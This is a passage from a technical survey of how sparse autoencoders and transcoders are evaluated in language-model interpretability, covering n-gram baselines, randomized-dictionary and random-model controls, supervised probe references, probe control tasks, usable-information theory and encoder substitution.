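A has captured only local statistics. B recovers 78% of the original's advantage on the distant tokens, so it has kept most of the long-range computation that A lacks. Its average is poor because of damage on the easy tokens. A researcher who saw only the last column would give both the same diagnosis.

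The local tokens are a poor test of how well either model handles longer context. The original model beats the n-gram model by only 0.2 on these tokens, so even a perfect replacement would do only slightly better than the n-gram model, and B's score for loss recovered would be a meaningless −700%. If a whole test set consisted of such tokens, a tie would show only that the text was too easy. A tie can therefore be evidence of a decoder limit only where the original model clearly beats the n-gram model on the same tokens.

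That condition holds on the distant tokens, so A's failure there means it lost something the original computes. The loss could still be a representational limit, because the MLPs might do this part of their work with dense activity like that in Ma and colleagues' example, which every sparse transcoder would lose. Telling a representational limit from a fault in the transcoders requires a stronger method on the same activations. If that method is also sparse and closes the gap, the transcoders were at fault.

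A replacement model can beat the n-gram reference even if its transcoders contribute very little, because it keeps the original model's attention layers. These can copy a name from earlier in the prompt, which a short n-gram model cannot do. A suitable control, based on the lookup table in tokenized SAEs, is to replace each MLP with a table that returns its average output for the current token, leave attention unchanged, and measure the loss again. If the transcoders do no better than these tables, the replacement model's advantage over n-grams comes from the attention layers.

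## Random dictionaries and untrained models as controls

A table of average outputs is a useful lower baseline for transcoders because it contains no learned features. For SAEs, researchers either fix part of the SAE at random values and keep the trained language model, or train an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights. If either control scores as well as an ordinary SAE on a trained language model, a high score is not evidence of learning in the part that the control randomizes.

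Such controls predate SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests it ran. The paper also cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a network's decision. Some of these maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights.

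### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

- With a frozen dictionary, the directions are random and never change, and the encoder learns to make the best of them.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's rows are random, so chance decides which activations each feature responds to. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.
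- With a soft-frozen dictionary, the directions start at random and can move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on the fraction of variance explained and three other metrics. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a feature from up to 15 texts that strongly activate it. A second copy of the model then uses the description to sort 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and the score is the share it sorts correctly. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates texts with some concept from texts without it, and measures how accurately a classifier can tell them apart using only that feature. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values at "Paris" with those at "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still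 outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at preserving the other.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active directions, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
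| Frozen dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen one averaged 0.88. About 30% of the features with a frozen random encoder scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. A random projection with a threshold is therefore enough to produce some features that a language model can describe. The rest scored 0.7 or lower, so the frozen encoder is well behind the trained SAE.

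Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. They report the best frozen version for each metric in their headline figures, but no single version comes close to the trained SAEs on every metric. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each version was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

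Automated interpretability and probing use only a feature's activity, which the encoder determines. The frozen-dictionary version has a fully trained encoder, so its probing score of 0.692 does not measure random features. The frozen-encoder version is the right control for these two metrics, and its margin over guessing on probing is about 62% of the trained SAE's.

A different problem with causal editing is that its score barely separates a working SAE from a broken one on some layers, so a tie there is uninformative. An edit that does nothing fails to change the country but preserves everything else, so it should average about 0.5. The frozen dictionary's 0.554 is not far above that. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained no variance and probed at chance but still scored 0.485, compared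 with 0.527 for its trained counterpart.

Some of the small gaps may also be noise. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the test suite Korznikov and colleagues used for their probing and editing tests. Chanin advises against using two of its other metrics and reports problems with noise between repeated runs in the remaining metrics.

### What a random dictionary can rebuild

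The random directions in the table explain 0.570 of the variance partly because they were drawn to have the same covariance as real activations, so they already contain some information about the model. With random directions spread evenly over the whole space, the figure falls to 0.430.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of directions alone accounts for this. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/48, or 0.02, with a given activation. But the dictionary has 73,728 directions, and the 160 closest to the activation have similarities of about 0.065. If the encoder picks those and weights each by its similarity $c_i$, the sum recovers a share of the activation's squared length of about

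$$\frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{160} c_i^2 \approx 0.69$$

which is 0.41. The calculation assumes nothing about the activation, which could be pure noise. For Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 directions, it gives 0.30. The measured values for evenly spread frozen dictionaries were 0.40 to 0.46 on Gemma and 0.27 to 0.29 on Llama.

A very large dictionary explains about 0.4 of the variance on Gemma, whatever its directions are. The trained SAE leaves 0.148 unexplained, about a quarter of what the evenly spread random dictionary leaves, and that difference must come from learning.

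The soft-frozen dictionary is less random than it sounds. A direction $d$ at the limit of its allowed movement can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that good scores can't come from alignment with meaningful features. However, a direction can fall short of a true feature and still carry a lot of information about it. Training can give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, nearly 30 times what chance would typically provide.

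Their own tests with tighter limits support this reading. When directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting values, explained variance was 0.691 and causal editing 0.681. When the same kind of starting directions were held fixed, the scores were 0.430 and 0.562. Letting the directions move slightly therefore makes a large difference. The soft-frozen SAE is more like an ordinary SAE early in training than like a random one. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had hardly moved, and its final value was 0.86.

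### Autoencoders on models that never learned anything

The second control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in a one-layer model, which keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens such as "file" or "nature". The others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them.

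Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the experiment on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions. The first was the model before any training. The second had new Gaussian weights, with the same mean and variance in each matrix as the trained weights. The third was the same except that it kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random input vector every time it occurred.

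For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature, a test called fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise condition scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. On reconstruction measures, the trained and random models were also mostly closer to each other than to the noise condition. Loss recovered is not useful here because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

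Training the SAE on more data or changing its dictionary size did not change the result. In one test on Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained deliberately poor SAEs with a small dictionary and only four active directions. Explained variance and loss recovered dropped clearly, but the automated interpretability score stayed about the same. The score can therefore fail to detect a serious fault in the SAE, as well as a model that has learned nothing.

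### How random models pass

The noise condition scores near chance even though its weights are trained. This suggests that the random models, whose weights are meaningless, score well because they still give each token a consistent vector.

That consistency survives random layers. Suppose the input is a sparse sum $h = Dz$, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. The output is

$$Wh = (WD)z$$

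which has the same sparse code $z$ with a different dictionary. In the simplest case, $z$ has one entry per token in the vocabulary and only the current token's entry is active. An SAE can then find a direction for "cabinet" in the output of a network that has learned nothing. The residual stream also helps, because each layer adds to the token's original vector instead of replacing it.

Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues tested small random MLPs on synthetic data. The outputs were sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which suggests that a random MLP may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. They do not determine which effect matters more in full-sized models.

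Dictionary size may explain the difference between small and large models. The SAEs had 64 directions for each activation dimension, which comes to 32,768 for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the smaller SAE had too few directions to give every token its own. Heap and colleagues similarly speculate that features become more specific, and easier to describe, as SAEs grow.

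A description gets a high score if it predicts when the feature is active, and "active on the word *tasks*" does this almost perfectly for a feature that responds to that word. The score doesn't depend on how the model computes or uses the feature. Heap and colleagues display nine features from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, and in its strongest examples each one responds to a single token, such as "trainers", "Stark" or "tasks". The labels can make such features sound like concepts. For example, the language model that wrote the labels described a feature that responds to "small" as detecting adjectives describing size.

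Changing the scorer only partly fixes the problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that the usual scores mix up how interpretable a feature is with how well a language model described it. Their test uses no description. A judge sees five texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Human judges were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.85. This removes the effect of bad descriptions, but a feature that responds to one token should be easy in this test too, since the same highlighted word appears in four of the five texts.

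### Features that random models lack

Several commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a forum discussion of the Heap results, blamed the evaluation. One noted that single-token features are the easiest for a language model to describe. A researcher quoted there was willing to bet that the features of well-trained SAEs are much worse on random networks than on real language models. The Heap paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its present title makes a narrower claim about the metrics, and the text explicitly rejects the conclusion that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

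Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does tell the models apart. For each feature, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, the average entropy rose with depth. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy alone isn't enough, since the features in the noise condition had high entropy and no meaning. The trained model stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and high interpretability scores. These are the features one would hope for, as they respond to many different words according to a pattern that someone can describe. A plural-subject feature would be among them if the SAE had found it.

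A further test examines how a feature affects later layers of the model. Bricken and colleagues observe that an SAE is trained only on activations, which combine properties of the text and the model, and gets no information about how later layers use them. If switching on a feature for DNA sequences makes the model predict more DNA, the match between the feature's trigger and its effect must therefore come from the model. There is no reason to expect such a match for features from a model with random weights.

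### What an equal score rules out

The two controls test different claims, and a tie in either is not evidence of a representational limit. When a frozen SAE ties with a trained one, either the metric is insensitive to the frozen component or training improved that component very little. The synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues contained true sparse features by construction, and most of their SAEs missed them, so an SAE can learn little even when the activations have exactly the right structure. When a random language model ties with a trained one, the structure of the text and the architecture are enough to produce that score, but the trained model may still contain much more, as the entropy results suggest.

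Beating a random model is also a weak test, because randomising every weight removes grammar, facts and word meanings at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists more selective controls, such as randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations or using a partly trained model. For grammatical number, a useful control would be a training snapshot from after the model has learned common words but before it has learned subject-verb agreement.

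A random encoder that does well can be evidence for structure in the model. Suppose a researcher has ten sentence pairs that differ in whether the subject is plural, and looks for encoder rows that give a higher value to the plural sentence every time. If the ten differences between the paired activations have nothing in common, each random row has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, and 73,728 rows will produce about 72 perfect "plural features" by luck. Finding one such feature in a trained SAE therefore shows nothing until the feature also works on new pairs. But if far more than 72 random rows pass, the ten differences probably share a direction. In that case the model represents number, or something else that the plural sentences have in common, even though no learned feature was used to find it.

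## Supervised readers as an upper reference

In the search for plural features among random encoder rows, the researcher already knew which sentence of each pair had the plural subject. She could use those labels to train a supervised reader, a model that predicts the label from the activation, and test it on new sentences. The reader's score would show how much there was to find, whereas n-gram models and random controls show how well a method can score while finding very little. If the reader can tell whether the subject is plural and the SAE has no feature for it, the information was in the activation, and the SAE either lost it or spread it over many features.

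The usual supervised reader is a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the activation's values into a probability. Researchers can also use labels to build a whole dictionary, which allows a closer comparison with an SAE.

### A dictionary computed from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such a dictionary for a task whose mechanism in GPT-2 small other researchers had already mapped. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. For every value $v$ of an attribute, the feature is the average activation over the prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

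$$u_v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{attribute} = v) - \bar h$$

The reconstruction is $\bar h$ plus one feature for each attribute, so exactly three features are active, each with a weight of one.

For grammatical number, the attributes would be the numbers of the subject and the second noun. The plural-subject feature would be the average activation at the end of phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets", minus the overall average. This works only if the two attributes vary independently. If plural subjects usually came with plural second nouns, the average would partly reflect the second noun's number too. When attributes are correlated like this, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the features together by least squares. They also prove that if no linear reader can detect an attribute, its averaged features shrink to zero as the data grow.

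They compared SAEs with this dictionary in three ways. To test approximation, they replaced activations with reconstructions and measured how much higher the model still scored "Mary" than "John". They also kept only the reconstruction error, to see whether performance collapsed.

To test control, the researchers changed one attribute inside the model. With the supervised dictionary, they could compute the edit directly as $h - u_v + u_{v'}$. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does when they insert an activation from a real prompt with the new value. An SAE has no labelled feature to swap, so they used a greedy search to remove some of the prompt's active features and add some from the other prompt, up to a fixed number. The search tried to bring the activation as close as possible to the real one, so an SAE can do well even if it divides the prompt into different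 concepts from the supervised dictionary's.

For interpretability, they compared the prompts that activate each feature with groups defined by the attributes, such as "Mary occurs once and comes first".

The supervised edits agreed with the real substitution more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the repeated name, where leaving the activation unchanged often gave the right answer. SAEs trained only on prompts from this task gave significantly worse approximations. Changing two to six of their features could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that occurs once. SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more features, sometimes to almost the entire reconstruction. On control, these web-text SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs with frozen random dictionaries. Yet both kinds of trained SAE had many features with clear interpretations,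 so an interpretability score alone would not have revealed the problem.

The general SAEs are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they have to cover all kinds of text, while the supervised dictionary covers one type of sentence. The task-trained SAEs don't have this disadvantage, although Makelov and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively.

The researchers traced one failure to its cause. One attention head uses both names to decide where to attend, and deleting either name's features changes the model's preference by a similar amount. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, SAEs found features for the names that occur once but few for the repeated names, whose supervised features are slightly shorter vectors. When the researchers subtracted part of the stronger features from the activations, SAEs found more features for the repeated names, and the number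 rose with the amount subtracted. The supervised dictionary represents each activation as a sum of a few directions, so the activations had the structure that SAEs are trained to recover, and the failure is a decoder limit.

A second failure, feature splitting, comes from the training objective. The order of the names has only two values, but SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic activations drawn from two round clusters. For any sparsity penalty, and even with unlimited data, an SAE with enough partly random features reached a lower training loss than the ideal SAE with one feature per cluster, so more training would not remove the splitting. They caution that splitting may not be an error, since a two-valued attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations.

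### Probes on activations and probes on features

Few tasks have a known list of attributes, but many datasets have labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They took the activation at the last token of each text, mostly from Gemma-2-9B, and trained two kinds of probe. SAE probes use only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differs most between the two classes. Baseline probes use the raw activation and include logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Probes are scored by AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

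An SAE probe will beat the baselines on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options helps. For each dataset, they picked the best method on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

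They expected SAEs to do better when good data are scarce, because a probe has little left to learn if a single feature stands for the concept. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the activations.

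One of the eight concerns whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. It detected an English phrase, much like the token features in earlier sections.

The choice of baseline also changed the result here. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baselines access to the whole text too, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight, and the figure fell to 8.7%. A supervised reader can serve as an upper reference only if it has access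 to at least as much of the text as the SAE probe.

A gap between the two kinds of probe doesn't reveal where the information went. Training the same linear probe on the reconstruction as well helps to locate it:

| Activation | Reconstruction | A few features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | a few features carry the concept |
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | the concept is spread over many features |
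| succeeds | fails | fails | the SAE lost it, and it remains in the error |
| fails | fails | fails | no linear reader found it |

Information often seems to be spread across many SAE features. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports probes that sort images into 100 classes using all of an SAE's features at once. Their accuracy was above 0.9 for every SAE on the vision model BLIP, and mostly above 0.85 on CLIP, the weakest of the three models tested. The features together therefore still held most of the class information.

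SAE reconstructions do lose some information, and how much depends on training. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity while each distorts a different concept. Deshpande added a term to the SAE's training loss that penalises differences between linear probes fitted to the activations and those fitted to the reconstructions. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the average difference by about 11% without raising the reconstruction error. This part of the information loss was a decoder limit, since the model, dictionary size and target sparsity stayed the same. But in a test on Pythia, probes restricted to a few features did not improve, so preserving a concept in the reconstruction does not necessarily gather it into a few features.

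Newer SAEs have not clearly solved the second problem. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* used the same 113 tasks to test a dictionary learned by sparse coding. Probes using the dictionary's best one or five features scored close to those using the strongest SAEs.

A supervised reader's accuracy also depends on the quality of its labels. One of the 113 datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote better than logistic regression did. A probe that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score zero on these sentences, so this result is only weak evidence that the feature is better. Over all sentences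 the two were about equally accurate, but the supervised probe had learned some of the labeling errors.

### Measuring the spread in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, several of which use a supervised reader as the reference. The most direct is the one for absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The researchers train a linear probe for each first letter and treat its direction as the true one. They then find the SAE's main features for that letter and look at words that the probe classifies correctly but that the main features only partly account for. If the main features contribute $M$ along the probe's direction and other features contribute $A$, the score for that word is

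$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Suppose that on "elephant" the "begins with e" feature contributes 1 and the "elephant" feature contributes 3. The score is 0.75, so three quarters of what the SAE retains about the first letter is in a feature whose label doesn't mention the first letter.

For most SAE designs, absorption got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 directions. It got only slightly worse for the Matryoshka SAE, which learns coarse and fine features together in a hierarchy. The Matryoshka SAE also had the best absorption scores, although its reconstructions were somewhat less accurate than those of the leading designs. All the SAEs read the same activations, so much of the absorption in the others is a decoder limit that reconstruction error does not measure.

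Another measure places the SAE between two references. A classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it partly learns gender. The researchers then delete the SAE features most related to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score, as Karvonen and colleagues define it, is

$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{supervised}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

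where each $A$ is an accuracy and the supervised classifier learned the professions directly. If deletion raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.75 and the supervised classifier reaches 0.95 (again invented), the SAE has delivered a third of the possible improvement.

The causal editing test with Paris and Tokyo also has a supervised reference. Karvonen and colleagues trained a method that learns its own directions from the labels. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE and about 0.5 for an edit that does nothing. If the set-ups are comparable, the SAE achieves about 60% of the supervised method's improvement over doing nothing. The supervised method also had more parameters and longer training, so 0.87 may be unattainable with any choice of SAE features.

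### When the reader does the work

The main objection to supervised readers is that a powerful one can compute the concept on its own. A large neural network with enough labelled data could learn to identify the subject of a sentence from activations that encode only the words. Its success would then be evidence about the reader and its training data, and researchers would wrongly blame the SAE for missing something the model never computed.

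Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing supervised readers with control tasks. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible answers but gives each word a random answer that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In a control task for number, "cabinet" might always count as plural and "keys" always as singular. Because the answers follow no rule, a reader can succeed only by memorising the answer for each word. A reader's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

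They tested readers of ELMo, an early language model, on assigning one of 45 parts of speech to each word:

| Reader | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network is only 0.1 points better than the linear reader on the real task but can memorise far more, so its small advantage is not evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear readers were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier to read.

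Control tasks measure only one way that a reader can supply the answer itself, which is by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is best solved by pure memorisation, whereas real language has words such as "love" that are sometimes nouns and sometimes verbs. A reader that memorises poorly could still combine several words into a new concept. The test can also be too strict, because activations contain the identity of the word, so success on a control task partly reflects the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a reader that looked unselective because it scored 74% on a control task, although other tests had suggested that it was selective.

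For grammatical number, testing the reader at "cabinet" instead of "keys", as in the n-gram comparison, is safer because memorising words does not help there. The reader can still combine whatever else the activation contains.

### Usable information and the XOR of two bits

Ordinary information theory doesn't help with that problem, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could recover everything in it, so in Shannon's sense it is as informative as the plain text, even though it is almost useless to someone who can't break the code.

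Their definition starts from a class $\mathcal V$ of permitted readers. Each reader $f$ takes an activation $h$ and assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$, and the class must also let a reader ignore the activation. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any permitted reader can approach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[h](y)\right]$$

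Usable information is how much the activation reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means the reader gets no activation. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible reader, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a narrower class, processing can increase usable information, as decryption does for the eavesdropper and as one layer of a model can do for the next.

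Let $a$ be 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and let $b$ do the same for the second noun. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the activation stores both bits along perpendicular directions:

$$h = a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$$

The XOR of the two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, which here means that the nouns differ in number. The average activation is $(d_1 + d_2)/2$ when they differ and also when they match. The best logistic reader therefore answers "50%" every time, and the usable information for linear readers is zero. (A linear threshold can get three of the four cases right, but never all four.) The averaging method of Makelov and colleagues would give this attribute a feature of length zero. A network with two hidden units gets every case right:

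$$\text{XOR} = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The usable information is one bit for a class of readers that includes such networks. Both calculations use the same activation and differ only in the permitted readers.

An SAE's encoder contains a ReLU, so it can compute a property that isn't linearly readable from the activation, and this is easy to miss. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "only the subject is plural", one for "only the second noun is plural" and one for "both are plural", with dictionary directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt 2$. These features reconstruct every activation exactly with 0.75 active features on average, whereas separate features for $a$ and $b$ need 1, so a sparsity penalty would favour the three features. A linear probe on this code can read the XOR by adding the first two features, although no linear probe on the activation can. An SAE probe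 that beats a linear probe may therefore be using something that the encoder computed, and a linear probe on the activation isn't a strict ceiling.

A representational limit is therefore always relative to a stated class of readers. The claim "the model does not represent whether the nouns differ" is incomplete. A testable version is that no linear reader recovers this information at this layer on these sentences. A reader that works on new data shows that its class can use at least as much information as that reader recovers. A reader's failure is weaker evidence, because a better reader in the same class may exist. Richer classes also need more data. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the estimation error that grows with the richness of the class and typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples.

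If a linear probe succeeds where an SAE fails, the concept is linearly present, but the failure could still be a representational limit of sparse methods. The probe can add up hundreds of weak contributions that no code with a few active directions would preserve, as with the dense reasoning component in Ma and colleagues' example. Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionary is stronger evidence of a decoder limit because it uses only three active features. A linear probe may also fail on new combinations of concepts because it learned only those in its training data.

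*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the information the activation adds to that in another variable. If that variable were the last three tokens, it would measure how much information the activation provides about the subject beyond what an n-gram table could use.

### Whether the model uses what a reader can decode

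A reader trained on activations can recover information that the rest of the model ignores. In an extreme case that Deshpande analyzes, rotating all activations in the same way leaves a retrained linear probe exactly as accurate as before, but the later layers, whose weights have not changed, can't process the rotated input properly. His SAEs show a milder version of this. Compared with ordinary SAEs, they preserved more of what linear probes can read, but GPT-2 did worse on the task with Mary and John when he inserted their reconstructions.

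The researcher again tests for use by editing the model's activations. For grammatical number, she computes the supervised features for singular and plural subjects, replaces the plural feature with the singular one in the activation for "the keys to the cabinet", and measures whether the model's prediction shifts from "are" to "is". She compares this shift with the effects of inserting the real activation from "the key to the cabinet" and of adding a random vector of the same length. Other predictions, such as the tense of the verb, should not change.

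An edit's success can be misleading if the edit creates an activation that no real input produces, as in the model with three internal numbers. This is less likely with Makelov and colleagues' features. They are differences between averages of real activations, so an edit moves the activation towards ones the model does produce.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues observe that once a model has moved information about a word to the position where it makes its prediction, a probe can still read that information at the original word, but deleting it there has no effect. An edit at "keys" in a late layer might therefore change nothing even if the model relied on the subject's number a few layers earlier. The researcher has to repeat the edit across layers and token positions before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

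## Replacing the encoder while keeping the dictionary

Suppose a linear probe can detect from the activation at "cabinet" whether the subject is plural, but no single SAE feature can. The probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not which part of the SAE failed to isolate it. The dictionary may have no direction for plural subjects, or it may have one that the encoder leaves inactive. To test the encoder on its own, researchers freeze the dictionary and compute the sparse codes with a stronger method.

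### The substitution test

The replacement is a reference encoder, which finds better codes but uses more computation. It can be an MLP trained to produce codes for the frozen dictionary, or an optimisation run from scratch for each activation. Unrolled encoders fall between the two, as networks whose layers each carry out one optimisation step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) uses the name SAE+ITO for a trained dictionary with inference-time optimisation. The researcher runs the old and new encoders on the same held-out activations and compares their reconstruction error, probe accuracy or any other score.

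For an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty, the loss of a code $z$ for the activation $h$ is

$$F(z) = \|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

and the amortisation gap on that activation is $F(z_{\text{SAE}}) - \min_z F(z)$. With $D$ fixed, this minimisation is convex, so an optimiser can get as close to the minimum as one likes and measure the gap accurately. If the limit is on the number of active directions instead, as in a TopK SAE, finding the best code is NP-hard. A search then gives only a lower bound on the gap.

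For a fair comparison, the two encoders should use the same number of active directions. The researcher can tune $\lambda$ until the average numbers match, or keep the $k$ largest weights and refit them by least squares. Both encoders should also allow weights of the same sign. An SAE encoder with a ReLU gives only positive weights, while some search methods also allow negative ones, which amounts to adding the opposite of every direction to the dictionary.

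A useful control keeps the directions that the SAE's encoder selected and refits only their weights. This undoes the shrinkage from the sparsity penalty without searching for new directions. If refitting accounts for all of the improvement from replacing the encoder, the original encoder was selecting suitable directions but giving them the wrong weights.

Changing the encoder also changes which texts activate each feature, so the old labels may no longer fit. A researcher looking for the plural-subject feature should repeat her search with the new codes.

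### An example with three directions

Take a dictionary with three directions of length one (up to rounding) and an activation that is the sum of two of them:

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1, 0), \quad d_3 = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), \quad h = d_1 + d_2 = (1, 1, 0)$$

A simple encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the activation. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, write this score as

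$$d_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j$$

where the sum is interference from other active features. The true weight of $d_3$ is zero, but it overlaps by 0.6 with each of the others and so scores 1.2. Both $d_1$ and $d_2$ score 1. An encoder that keeps the top two scores therefore selects $d_3$ and, breaking the tie at random, perhaps $d_1$.

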